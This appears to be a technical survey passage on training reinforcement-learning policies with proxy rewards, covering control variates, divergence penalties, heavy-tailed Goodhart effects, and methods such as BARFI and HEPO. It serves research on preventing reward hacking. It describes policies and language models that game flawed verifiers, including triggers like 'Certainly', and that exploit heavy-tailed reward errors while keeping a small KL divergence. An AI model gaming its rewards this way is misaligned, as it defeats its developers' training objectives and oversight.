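In another test, a policy designed small neural networks for classifying images. The target reward was a network's accuracy after 200 passes through the training data, and the proxy was its accuracy after only 10. Using the proxy reduced the number of target evaluations needed even when the low-fidelity environment covered a smaller set of designs, though the reduction was larger when both environments covered the same set.

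### A control variate for the policy gradient

A table of values is impossible for a robot with continuous joint angles. Liu, Neary and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Fidelity Policy Gradient Algorithms*, and its retitled revision, *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation*, apply the correction to the policy gradient instead. For each episode they calculate

$$X = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} G_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

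With the returns $G_t$ held fixed, the gradient of $X$ with respect to $\theta$ is the REINFORCE estimate for that episode, apart from the factor $1/T$. Each update then has six steps:

1. Draw one random number per time step and run the policy in the target environment. The policy outputs a mean and a spread for each action, and the action is the mean plus the spread times the random number.
2. Reset the simulator to the same starting state and run the policy there with the same random numbers.
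3. Calculate $X^h$ for the target episode and $X^l$ for its simulator partner. To reduce the variance further, subtract an estimate of each state's value from the returns in both.
4. Run many more simulator episodes with new random numbers, and average their values of $X^l$ to get $\hat\mu^l$.
5. Update running estimates of the correlation and the two standard deviations, and set $\hat c = -\hat\rho\,\hat\sigma^h/\hat\sigma^l$.
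6. Change the policy in the direction of the average gradient of $X^h + \hat c\,(X^l - \hat\mu^l)$.

Sharing random numbers makes the paired episodes similar without forcing their actions to be identical. Suppose the random number is 1.1 and the policy outputs a mean torque of 0.20 with a spread of 0.5, so the target action is 0.75. If the simulated robot is in a slightly different posture, where the mean is 0.25, its action is 0.80. Both robots push harder than usual at the same moment, but each acts on its own state. Every simulator episode follows the policy and the simulator's own dynamics, so the paired and unpaired simulator episodes have the same average. This avoids the weakness in Khairy and Balaprakash's pairing.

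Liu and colleagues also tried resetting the simulator to the target's state every few steps. This strengthened the correlation and sped up early learning in one task, but it reduced performance in another, where the dynamics differed more. The resets introduce bias because they make the paired episodes unrepresentative of the simulator's average. The main experiments don't use them.

The running estimates give 95% of the weight to earlier updates and 5% to the current one, so $\hat c$ is almost independent of the samples it corrects. But $\hat c$ then reflects somewhat older policies, whose correlation may have been different.

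#### The convergence theorem

Liu and colleagues proved a bound on how close training gets to a point where the target gradient is zero. With step sizes $\alpha_k$, it says that after $K$ updates

$$\min_{k \le K} \mathbb{E}\lVert \nabla V(\theta_k)\rVert^2 \le \frac{V(\theta^*) - V(\theta_1) + (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2 L}{2}\sum_k \alpha_k^2}{\sum_k \left(\alpha_k - \frac{L}{2}\alpha_k^2\right)}$$

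where $V$ is the return in the target environment, $\theta^*$ is the best set of parameters, $\sigma^2$ limits the variance of the target-only gradient estimate, and $L$ limits how quickly the true gradient can change. The theorem assumes that:

- rewards in both environments are bounded
- the gradients of the policy's log-probabilities are bounded and change smoothly
- the target-only gradient estimate is unbiased
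- the correlation is at least $\rho$ in size for every possible policy
- the step sizes shrink, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite.

Setting $\rho=0$ gives the bound for training on target data alone. The correlation reduces only the noise term in the numerator. The distance from the starting policy to the best one stays the same, so a strong correlation helps little when the gradient estimate is already accurate. The theorem also guarantees that the target gradient goes to zero, but this may happen at a policy that is only locally best.

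The proof has a gap where it derives the size of the benefit. The correlation $\rho$ is between $X^h$ and $X^l$, while $\sigma^2$ describes the gradient of $X^h$, and the variances of $X^h$ and its gradient needn't shrink by the same factor. For instance, with continuous actions, measuring torque in different units adds a constant to every log-probability, which changes $X$ and its correlation but not the gradient. The factor $1-\rho^2$ is therefore best read as an approximation, though the gradient estimate remains unbiased for a fixed $c$.

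### Experiments with different physics

Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments use the same reward in both environments and change only the physics. They used three simulated robots: the hopper, a two-legged walker and the half-cheetah. For the target environments, they multiplied the hopper's normal gravity, or the other two robots' normal friction, by 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 5, which gave 15 settings in total. Each update used 100 target samples, 100 paired simulator samples and 9,000 further simulator samples. They ran each method 20 times per setting.

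On the hopper and the walker, the control variate improved the average final return over target-only training in all eight settings with mild or moderate changes (0.5 to 2 times), and each improvement was statistically significant. No other method tested produced consistent improvements. At 5 times the normal value, the correlation was close to zero and the gain disappeared.

Simulator data were less useful for the half-cheetah. Training in the simulator alone did significantly worse than target-only training, even under mild and moderate changes. So did DARC, which penalises unrealistic simulator transitions. The control variate made little difference for this robot. PAR, which penalises transitions that a learned model of the target predicts poorly and also trains on target data, did significantly better than target-only training, but its penalty had to be tuned separately for each robot.

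Liu and colleagues counted a method as collapsing when its median result fell below half that of target-only training. They added 24 settings with five runs each, including some where a robot's joint had a reduced range of motion. The table shows the number of collapses across all 39 settings, measured by final return and by average return over training.

| Method | Collapses at the end | Collapses on average over training |
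|---|---|---|
| Control variate | 2 | 0 |
| PAR | 4 | 2 |
| DARC | 12 | 8 |
| Simulator only | 13 | 10 |

The control variate is more robust, but DARC and PAR sometimes gained much more when policies trained in the simulator happened to transfer well, because they trained directly on simulator data. On some hopper settings, the simulator-only policy even matched one trained on 15 times as much target data. But it was hard to predict when this would happen. For example, simulator data helped more when gravity was doubled than when it was halved.

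Liu and colleagues rebuilt DARC and PAR on REINFORCE so that every method would use the same learning algorithm. This may make the comparison unfair to DARC and PAR, which may work better with their original algorithms. However, both received more tuning than the control variate.

One of the control variate's two collapses happened on the half-cheetah with five times the friction, where it tracked target-only training at first and then became unstable. Liu and colleagues suspect that noise in the estimate $\hat c$ was the cause. Their theorem treats $c$ as known, so it does not rule out a failure caused by such noise.

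#### How much data the method needs

The gain shrinks as target data become more plentiful. On the hopper with 1.2 times the normal friction, the improvement was large with 100 or 200 target samples per update. It mostly disappeared above 500, although a small but significant gain remained at 2,000. This fits the theorem, because larger batches reduce the noise term even without the simulator.

More simulator data helped when the physics was similar. On the same task, learning was clearly faster with 100 or 200 times as much simulator data as target data than with twice as much. The formula for the variance factor predicts this, since twice as much data gives only two thirds of the possible variance reduction and 100 times as much gives 99%. With half the normal friction, learning speed showed no clear trend with the amount of simulator data.

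Sharing random numbers helped most when the physics was similar. With 1.2 times the friction, learning was much slower without shared random numbers, but with half the friction the difference was small. If the simulator were perfect and deterministic, each pair of episodes would be identical and their contributions would cancel, leaving only the simulator's average gradient. When the physics differs a lot, the paired robots' trajectories diverge even if they share random numbers.

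The first version of the paper also reports results with PPO. On the hopper, using a simulator with 90% of the target's gravity, the method raised the average return after a million steps from 337 to 714. With 70% gravity, the return was 527. On the half-cheetah, the 90% simulator raised the return from 655 to 767, but the 70% simulator lowered it to 541. The convergence theorem does not cover these results because PPO's gradient has some bias in exchange for less variance.

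### The negated reward

Liu and colleagues tested a misspecified reward by setting the hopper simulator's reward to the negative of the target reward. Training only in the simulator failed completely because the policy learned to end each episode as quickly as possible. Training only on target data made limited progress with so few samples per update. The control variate, which combines both sources, did substantially better than either alone.

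All three methods used REINFORCE without subtracting value estimates. The other experiments used one value function, learned from target data, for both environments, but with a negated reward, each environment would need its own.

This is an easy case. Liu and colleagues do not report whether the physics also differed or how strong the correlation was, but the arithmetic for identical physics is simple. The simulated hopper is deterministic once its starting state and actions are fixed, so paired episodes would have exactly opposite returns and $X^l = -X^h$. The correlation is then −1 and the best $c$ is 1, which gives

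$$Z = X^h + (-X^h - \mu^l) = -\mu^l$$

The target episodes cancel out, leaving the simulator's average gradient with its sign reversed, estimated from a large amount of auxiliary data. Developers who knew that the reward was inverted could have reversed it themselves and trained in the simulator alone. With the control variate, they don't need to suspect an inversion, because the sign is estimated from the target data.

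Developers lose that advantage if they switch the correction off whenever the current batch shows a negative correlation. Liu and colleagues did this in the experiments with different physics, reasoning that identical rewards should produce a positive correlation, so a negative one was probably a fluke. In the negated-reward experiment, the same rule would have switched the correction off for nearly every batch. Developers can use the rule only if they are already confident that the proxy isn't inverted.

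### A proxy that is right in some states and inverted in others

Real proxies are rarely wrong so uniformly. Suppose half of all episodes start in a warehouse, where the proxy reward is right, and half start in a kitchen, where its sign is flipped. Returns average zero and have the same variance in both places. The proxy return equals the target return in the warehouse and its negative in the kitchen, so the two covariances cancel. The overall correlation is therefore zero, and so is the best single $c$. The control variate does not reduce variance, even though anyone who knew the starting place could calculate the target return exactly from the proxy return.

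If the proxy is inverted in a share $f$ of episodes, the correlation is $1-2f$ and the variance factor is

$$1-(1-2f)^2 = 4f(1-f)$$

This gives 0.36 when 10% of episodes are inverted, 0.84 at 30%, 1 at 50% and 0.36 again at 90%. A proxy that is inverted in 90% of episodes is therefore as useful as one that is inverted in 10%, and a proxy that is inverted in half of them is useless.

In this example, separate coefficients of $c=-1$ in the warehouse and $c=1$ in the kitchen reduce the variance to zero. Khairy and Balaprakash's method similarly estimates a coefficient for each state and action, although returns that include both kinds of state would still partly cancel. Liu and colleagues' method uses one coefficient for everything. Developers could divide the episodes into groups, but they would have to guess which groups matter, and they would have fewer pairs for estimating each coefficient.

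### Choosing among a few actions

A control variate can also help in a bandit problem, where a learner chooses repeatedly among a few actions. Ji and colleagues study the case where a machine-learning model predicts the reward of each trial, and these predictions are the proxy reward. For example, the learner might need to find which of several videos users watch longest, while the model predicts how long a particular user will watch a given video. Running the model in advance on thousands of other users gives its average prediction for each video.

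The predictions can be useful even if they don't rank the videos correctly. For example, the model might predict only how much each user tends to watch, regardless of the video. If a video happened to reach unusually keen users, the model will predict more watching than average for those users, and the learner can lower the video's score accordingly.

Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, calculates the corrected average for each action, adds a margin for uncertainty, and chooses the action with the highest total. It doesn't require a limit on the model's bias or advance knowledge of the correlation. This is consistent with Cheung and Lyu's proof that no learner can safely exploit auxiliary data with an unknown bias, because their learner sees auxiliary rewards only before the target trials and can't pair the two. With MLA-UCB, each trial produces both a prediction and a real reward, and the learner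 never uses the prediction's average as evidence of which action is better.

Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap between action $k$ and the best action, $\sigma_k^2$ the variance of its reward, and $\rho_k$ the correlation between its predictions and rewards. If rewards and predictions are jointly normal and there are enough advance predictions, the total reward lost over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sum_{k \ne k^*} \frac{2\Delta_k \log T}{\log\left(1 + \dfrac{\Delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2(1-\rho_k^2)}\right)}$$

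plus terms that grow more slowly. The sum leaves out the best action, $k^*$. Ji and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm that performs reasonably on every such problem can do better in the long run.

When the gaps are small compared with the noise, the loss shrinks to a fraction $1-\rho_k^2$ of its original size. The saving is smaller for larger gaps, because distinguishing such actions takes few trials anyway. For example, if the gap equals the standard deviation of the rewards, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the loss to about 52% of its original size, compared with 36% when the gap is small.

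In simulations with five actions, Ji and colleagues gave the best action the lowest average prediction, so a learner that ranked actions by the predictions would have put it last. MLA-UCB still lost less reward than standard UCB whenever $\rho^2$ was above 0.1 and there were at least 500 advance predictions per action. With predictions from a nearly useless model ($\rho^2 = 0.002$), the two algorithms performed about equally.

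Two tests on real data had much weaker correlations than 0.8. In one, the learner had to find the most accurate of three commercial language models on exam questions, and the proxy was whether Llama 3.1 70B, a model that anyone can run locally, answered the same questions correctly. Its answers indicate how hard a question is but not which commercial model is best, and the average $\rho^2$ was 0.146. In the other test, which used viewing records from a video app, the average was 0.073. The losses fell roughly in proportion to $\rho^2$, which implies real but small savings of about 15% and 7% from nearly free data.

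The guarantee requires the advance predictions to come from the same population as the later trials. If last year's users watched more than this year's, the proxy average is wrong and the correction no longer averages to zero. Ji and colleagues show that the number of advance predictions has to grow only slightly faster than $\log T$, so developers can rely on recent data, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

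### Experts and automatic checkers

Pairing is easier when a checker stands in for an expert, because both can grade the same response. Suppose an expert grades 100 responses, and the checker grades those and 10,000 others from the same policy. The control variate then gives a better estimate of the policy's accuracy than the expert's grades alone. If the checker's errors are random, its correlation with a perfect expert is

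$$\rho = J\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = \rho^+ + Jp$$

where $p$ is the share of correct responses and $q$ is the share that the checker accepts. For error rates of 0.1 and 0.3 and a policy that is right half the time, the correlation is 0.61, which leaves 62% of the variance. The expert's grades are then worth 1.6 times as many. An inverted checker with a false-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-negative rate of 0.7 has a correlation of −0.50 and leaves 75%.

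The benefit declines as the policy improves. If the error rates stay at 0.1 and 0.3 but 95% of responses are correct, the correlation drops to 0.28, because most of the checker's rejections are then mistakes.

Exploitable errors do less damage here than in ordinary RLVR. If the policy starts writing a phrase that the checker always accepts, the checker's verdicts stop varying and no longer correlate with the expert's grades. The control variate then stops reducing variance, but it doesn't reward the phrase, because the objective still depends only on the expert's grades. Khairy and Balaprakash, Liu and colleagues, and Ji and colleagues did not train language models this way in their experiments, so it is unknown how well the method would work for a large model's gradient.

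### What the method costs

The largest drawback is that training requires target data throughout. The hopper runs that varied the batch size used a million target steps, or 10,000 updates at 100 samples each. Liu and colleagues' target environments were all simulations, where a million steps are easy to collect. With an expert grading responses instead, the same number of updates would require a million grades.

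The correlation also limits how fast the method can learn. With a simulator correlation of 0.5, each target sample is as useful as 1.3 target samples would be without the simulator, however many simulator samples the developers generate. Methods that train directly on the proxy don't have this limit, so they can do much better when the proxy is right.

For control tasks, the simulator has to allow resets to chosen states. Liu and colleagues need to start it from the same state as each target episode, and Khairy and Balaprakash need to start it from any state and action. A real robot's starting position may be hard to measure precisely enough to reproduce in the simulator, and some simulators cannot start from an arbitrary position.

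An old dataset is harder to use than a simulator because the method needs the proxy's average under the current policy, which changes with every update. Liu and colleagues suggest re-weighting old episodes by how likely the current policy is to produce them, but this adds variance. Pairing would also require a record of the random numbers used to choose each old action, which few datasets contain.

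A control variate does not help a policy find its first success. If every target episode so far has had a return of zero, the estimated covariance is zero and so is $\hat c$, even if the simulator contains a perfect demonstration of the task. The proxy could help by guiding exploration, but it would then affect the policy's behaviour as well as the variance of the estimate.

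## Limiting how far a policy follows the proxy reward

A control variate needs target data at every update, which many developers cannot afford to collect. They have to train on the proxy reward itself and limit how far the policy follows it. If no target reward is available during training, they can keep the policy close to one they already trust. If some is available, they can use it to set the proxy's weight, or they can occasionally replace the proxy verifier with an accurate one.

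### Staying close to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the target reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less target reward than the reference policy.

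The definition fits the traffic task in which the controlled car learned to stop on the ramp. When cars drive as people do, higher average speed correlates with shorter commutes, so average speed looks like a good proxy. People almost never stop on a ramp forever, so data on their driving does not show that the correlation fails in that case. The definition excludes inverted proxies, whose correlation is negative, and the method based on it does not help with them.

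Let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be a policy's occupancy measure multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so that it adds up to 1, and let $d_0$ be the same for the reference policy $\pi_0$. The chi-squared divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_0) = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(d_\pi(s,a) - d_0(s,a))^2}{d_0(s,a)}$$

Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ the standard deviations of the target and proxy rewards. With returns also multiplied by $1-\gamma$, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

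$$\frac{V(\pi)-V(\pi_0)}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\hat V(\pi)-\hat V(\pi_0)}{\hat\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d_\pi\|d_0)}\right)$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy then equals $\rho$ times the target plus a remainder with mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$. A new policy can raise its proxy return by improving on the target or by more often visiting places where the remainder is high. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gain from the remainder to the square root in the formula, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from improving on the target.

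Suppose the three actions have target rewards of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.0, and the reference policy chooses them with probabilities of 50%, 48% and 2%. The biased proxy adds 1.2 to the reward for action 3. Since the reference policy rarely takes that action, the correlation between the proxy and target rewards is 0.70 under that policy. The table gives the proxy gain and the penalty in standard deviations of the proxy.

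| New policy | Proxy gain | Penalty | Guaranteed change in target return | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.91 | 0.71 | at least +0.07 | +0.21 |
| Always action 3 | 1.89 | 4.97 | at least −1.00 | −0.79 |
| Action 1 94%, action 3 6% | 0.98 | 0.70 | at least +0.09 | +0.15 |

Without the penalty, training would settle on action 3. The last row shows the policy with the highest proxy gain after the penalty. It takes the falsely rewarded action three times as often as the reference policy, but earns 0.94 instead of 0.79.

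The maximum guaranteed improvement is smaller for weaker proxies, despite the factor $1/\rho$, because a weaker correlation also increases the penalty. This maximum is $\frac{1-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}{\rho}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, which is $0.41\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for a correlation of 0.7 and $0.10\sqrt{\chi^2}$ for 0.2.

The bound may not guarantee any improvement. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues constructed a task in which some policy beats the reference on both rewards, but the bound's right-hand side is not positive for any policy. In such a task, the policy with the highest penalised proxy reward is no better than the reference. The method also cannot discover new behaviour, because any action that the reference policy never takes has an infinite penalty.

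### Why the penalty applies to occupancy measures

Developers who train language models on learned rewards usually penalise the KL divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the reference policy's. In a long task, a tiny change in these probabilities can greatly change how much time the policy spends in each state. Suppose the reference policy has a 1% chance per step of leaving a safe state for good, and the new policy has a 2% chance. The KL divergence between their action probabilities is only 0.004 per step, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the share of time spent in the safe state falls from 50% to 34%.

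Laidlaw and colleagues used this kind of task to prove that no penalty in a broad class of action-based penalties can guarantee an improvement. Similarly, in their simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy reward included the cost of insulin, so a policy gave slightly less of it at each step and left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Penalties on actions and on occupancy measures are identical when a language model's whole response is treated as one action. They generally differ for an agent that uses tools over many turns, because the environment's reactions also affect which states the agent reaches.

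The chi-squared divergence also penalises behaviour that is rare under the reference policy much more than the KL divergence does. If the new policy does something 1,000 times as often as the reference policy, that behaviour contributes $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ to the average that defines the KL divergence and 999 to the average that defines the chi-squared divergence.

Nobody can calculate these divergences exactly in a large task. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train a classifier to distinguish the two policies' states and actions. Its log-odds $\hat d(s,a)$ estimate the logarithm of $d_\pi/d_0$, and the policy trains on the adjusted reward

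$$R'(s,a) = \hat R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\hat\chi^2}}\,e^{\hat d(s,a)}$$

where $\hat R$ is the proxy and $\hat\chi^2$ is the estimated divergence. The theory recommends $\lambda = \hat\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The exponential makes training unstable, so they limit how large the correction can get and drop outliers when they estimate the divergence. This weakens the penalty on the most unusual behaviour, which the theory says should cost the most.

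### Results by environment

Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five environments. Three of them, the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulations, come from Pan and colleagues' experiments. In the fourth, they trained a small language model on the scores of a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the target. In the fifth, a robot in a small grid world had to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler that made every tomato look watered.

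The table gives the median target score of five runs, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better throughout.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
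| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, training on the proxy alone produced a policy worse than the reference policy, while adding a chi-squared penalty on occupancy measures produced one better than the reference. The penalised policy achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the target reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task.

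In the glucose task, a KL penalty on occupancy measures did nearly as well as chi-squared, at −48.9, so most of the benefit came from penalising occupancy measures. Chi-squared made more difference in the tomato task, where KL on occupancy measures scored only 6.86. In the traffic task, a chi-squared penalty that compared only the states visited, not the actions, scored −2.18, barely better than the reference policy.

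For the language model, GPT-4o mini also compared the trained policies' responses with the reference policy's. Every policy trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL penalty gave a similar median, but one of the five policies trained with it won only 11.9%. The chi-squared penalty seems more reliable, although neither penalty produced a policy much better than the reference.

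These scores are for the best penalty strength, which was apparently chosen using the target reward, so the experiments used more target information than the training did. In the traffic task, a quarter of the best strength gave a score of −54, almost as bad as no penalty. Developers could instead estimate the correlation from target labels on the reference policy's behaviour and use the recommended $\lambda$. They can also use a learned reward model's error on such labels to bound the correlation, which is at least $1-\epsilon$ if the model's mean squared error is at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the target reward's variance.

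### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-at}$. Policies then exist with arbitrarily high proxy return and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy, but with target return hardly any better than the reference policy's.

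The construction increases the probability of errors above $t$ to $c/t$, which raises the average proxy reward by about $c$ or more. As $t$ grows, this gain requires fewer of these extreme responses. The policy's other responses stay almost the same, and so does its target return, provided extreme target rewards are much rarer than extreme errors.

The table applies this to a gain of at least 10, for three possible distributions of the error.

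| Chance of an error above t | t | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000 | 9.9 | about $10^{430}$ |
| $e^{-t}$ | 1,000,000 | 10.0 | far larger |
| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| $t^{-3}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 100,000,000 |
| $t^{-1.5}$ | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3.1 |
| $t^{-1.5}$ | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

The KL penalty fails for both power laws. Kwa and colleagues point out that applying it to occupancy measures would not help. The chi-squared penalty still works for $t^{-3}$, because the penalty for exploiting the errors rises as they become more extreme, but it fails for $t^{-1.5}$.

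The difference is the variance, which is finite for $t^{-3}$ and infinite for $t^{-1.5}$. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem assumes that the proxy reward has a finite standard deviation $\hat\sigma$ under the reference policy. No policy can then gain more than $\hat\sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in proxy reward, so a small chi-squared divergence rules out a huge gain. If the variance is infinite, the correlation is undefined and the theorem does not apply.

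If the variance of the errors is finite but very large, the guarantee still holds but has little practical value. For example, if the errors are independent of the target reward and have ten times its standard deviation, the correlation between proxy and target is about 0.1, and the guaranteed improvement is at most $0.05\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

It is unclear how often real proxies have such errors. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from a 7-billion-parameter language model with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring for this one reward model, though a better search might find more exploitable sequences.

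Light-tailed errors alone don't make a proxy reward safe to optimize. Kwa and colleagues proved that loosening the KL penalty raises the target return without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of an unbounded target reward. But the target reward eventually fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so at least one of these conditions probably failed.

Dependence between the proxy's error and the target reward can alone remove the benefit of selecting for high proxy scores. Suppose the target reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds noise with standard deviation 2 only to responses whose target reward lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero at every level of target reward. But almost all of the highest proxy scores belong to mediocre responses that received large positive noise, so selecting for increasingly high scores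 brings the average target reward back to 0.

Verifiers that output only 0 or 1 cannot have heavy-tailed errors, but a KL penalty may still be too weak to prevent exploitation. Suppose 5% of the initial policy's responses contain a trigger that the verifier wrongly rewards. A policy that always uses the trigger can have a KL divergence from the initial policy of only $\ln 20 \approx 3$. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the penalty is about 0.03, while the false reward can be almost 1.

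### Letting the target reward set the proxy's weight

If target rewards are available during training, developers can use them to learn how much of the proxy to keep. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, do this with BARFI, a method that learns a reward function and a policy together. It takes the target reward $r$ and the proxy reward $\hat r$ and combines them as

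$$r_\phi(s,a) = \phi_1(s,a) + \phi_2(s)\,r(s,a) + \phi_3(s)\,\hat r(s,a)$$

The parameters $\phi$ include a separate proxy weight $\phi_3(s)$ for each state, so BARFI can keep the proxy where it helps and cancel it elsewhere.

The optimisation has two levels. At the inner level, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change to maximise the combined reward. At the outer level, $\phi$ changes to raise the target return of the policy that the inner level produces:

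$$\max_\phi\; V(\theta(\phi)), \qquad \theta(\phi) = \text{the policy after training on } r_\phi$$

BARFI also learns the inner level's discount factor and penalises large values of it. This favours combined rewards that quickly indicate whether an action was good.

The outer level has to predict how a change in the reward would change the trained policy. At the end of inner training, the policy gradient $\Delta(\theta,\phi)$ is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\phi$ gives

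$$\frac{d\theta}{d\phi} = -\left(\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\theta}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial\Delta}{\partial\phi}, \qquad \frac{dV}{d\phi} = \frac{dV}{d\theta}\,\frac{d\theta}{d\phi}$$

For example, suppose a policy has one parameter $\theta$, the target return is $-\frac12(\theta-1)^2$, and the proxy return is $-\frac12(\theta-3)^2$. Inner training maximises the target return plus $\phi$ times the proxy return, so $\Delta = (1-\theta)+\phi(3-\theta)$. With $\phi=1$, training ends at $\theta=2$, between the two optima. The formulas give $d\theta/d\phi = 0.5$ and $dV/d\theta=-1$, so $dV/d\phi=-0.5$. The outer level therefore reduces the proxy's weight $\phi$.

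A neural network has too many parameters for the matrix to be inverted directly, so Gupta and colleagues approximate the inverse with a series, which keeps time and memory proportional to the number of parameters. Each cycle collects new episodes with their target rewards, updates $\phi$ and the discount factor, and then trains the policy further on all the stored episodes.

#### The grid-world test

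In one test, the target reward was 100 for reaching a goal in the corner of a grid, and the proxy gave 50 for each visit to the centre. The centre lies on the way to the goal, so the bonus could help an agent that has not yet found the goal. But an agent trained on the sum of the two rewards can learn to return to the centre forever, which would be worth about 2,500 with a discount factor of 0.99 and a visit every two steps. BARFI learned to penalise entering the centre, so its policy avoided the loop.

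Potential-based shaping would also have kept the agent from gaining reward by looping, but it applies only to rewards that depend on states. Gupta and colleagues also tested proxies that reward particular actions. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, one proxy rewarded the actions of a good policy and another rewarded those of a bad one. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, one proxy was based on a good strategy and another rewarded high speed.

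| Task and proxy | BARFI | Target and proxy added together |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, good proxy | 487.2 | 498.9 |
| CartPole, misleading proxy | 475.5 | 9.0 |
| MountainCar, good proxy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, partly helpful proxy | 0.90 | 0.63 |

BARFI lost little performance when the proxy was good and avoided complete failure when the proxy was misleading. The comparison did not include a policy trained on the target reward alone, so it does not show whether BARFI learned anything from the misleading proxy or ignored it.

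The outer level fails when its gradient is zero, because $\phi$ then stops changing. This happens if the policy never reaches the goal, since $dV/d\theta$ is then zero. It also happens when a small change in the reward leaves the best policy exactly as it was, which is often the case. Gupta and colleagues add a penalty on the policy's parameters or a bonus for varied actions so that the policy changes gradually with the reward. In practice, inner training also stops before $\Delta$ is exactly zero, so the outer gradient is approximate.

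### Gradient similarity and HEPO

Du and colleagues proposed a simpler rule in 2018, which uses the proxy only when its gradient agrees with the target's. The inputs are two estimated gradients at the current policy, $g$ for the target return and $\hat g$ for the proxy return. With step size $\alpha$, the weighted version of the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\left(g + \max(0, \cos(g,\hat g))\,\hat g\right)$$

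The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and negative if they are more than 90 degrees apart. The rule drops the proxy term when the cosine is negative, so that term never points against $g$, and a small enough step always raises the target return if the gradients are exact. For the policy that chooses each of the three actions with equal probability, the cosine is −0.43 for the biased proxy and −1 for the inverted one, so the rule drops both. This is safe but discards useful information, because a control variate could use the inverted proxy to remove all the variance.

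Noise in the target gradient can make this rule discard a useful proxy. If the noise is ten times as large as the gradient and unrelated to its direction, even a perfect proxy gradient has a cosine of only about 0.1 with the noisy estimate, so the rule almost discards it. The cosine is hardest to estimate when target data are scarce, which is also when a proxy could help most. If the policy has never earned any target reward, $g$ is zero and the rule has nothing to compare the proxy gradient with.

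HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization) compares whole policies instead of gradients. It trains one policy $\hat\pi$ on the proxy alone and another policy $\pi$ on the sum of the two rewards, and requires $\pi$ to do at least as well as $\hat\pi$ on the target:

$$\max_\pi\; V(\pi) + \hat V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V(\hat\pi)$$

A multiplier $\lambda$ enforces the constraint by changing the objective to $(1+\lambda)V(\pi) + \hat V(\pi)$. When $\pi$ earns less target reward than $\hat\pi$, $\lambda$ rises and gives the target more weight, and when $\pi$ earns more, $\lambda$ falls. Both policies and the multiplier change during training, which requires target rewards for episodes from each policy.

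This constraint is useful when the proxy alone produces a decent policy, but it offers little protection against a very bad proxy. Suppose the proxy's reward for action 3 were 2.5 instead of 1.2. The proxy-only policy would choose action 3 and earn a target reward of 0. Every policy earns at least that much, so every policy would satisfy the constraint and the multiplier would fall to zero. HEPO would then maximize the sum of the two rewards, which would be 2.5 for action 3 and 2.0 for action 1. It could therefore choose the worst action without violating its constraint.

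### Occasional checks by an accurate verifier

Developers can grade some of a language model's training responses with an accurate but expensive verifier. Egashira and colleagues tested this on their arithmetic task by replacing a flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals.

Accuracy had levelled off with two flawed verifiers, one that accepted approximate answers and one that accepted any response containing "Certainly". Using the perfect verifier once every 10 steps mostly fixed this. Accuracy kept rising, though more slowly than with the perfect verifier at every step. The run with the "python" trigger still collapsed on this schedule, only slightly later. Using the perfect verifier every second step prevented that collapse.

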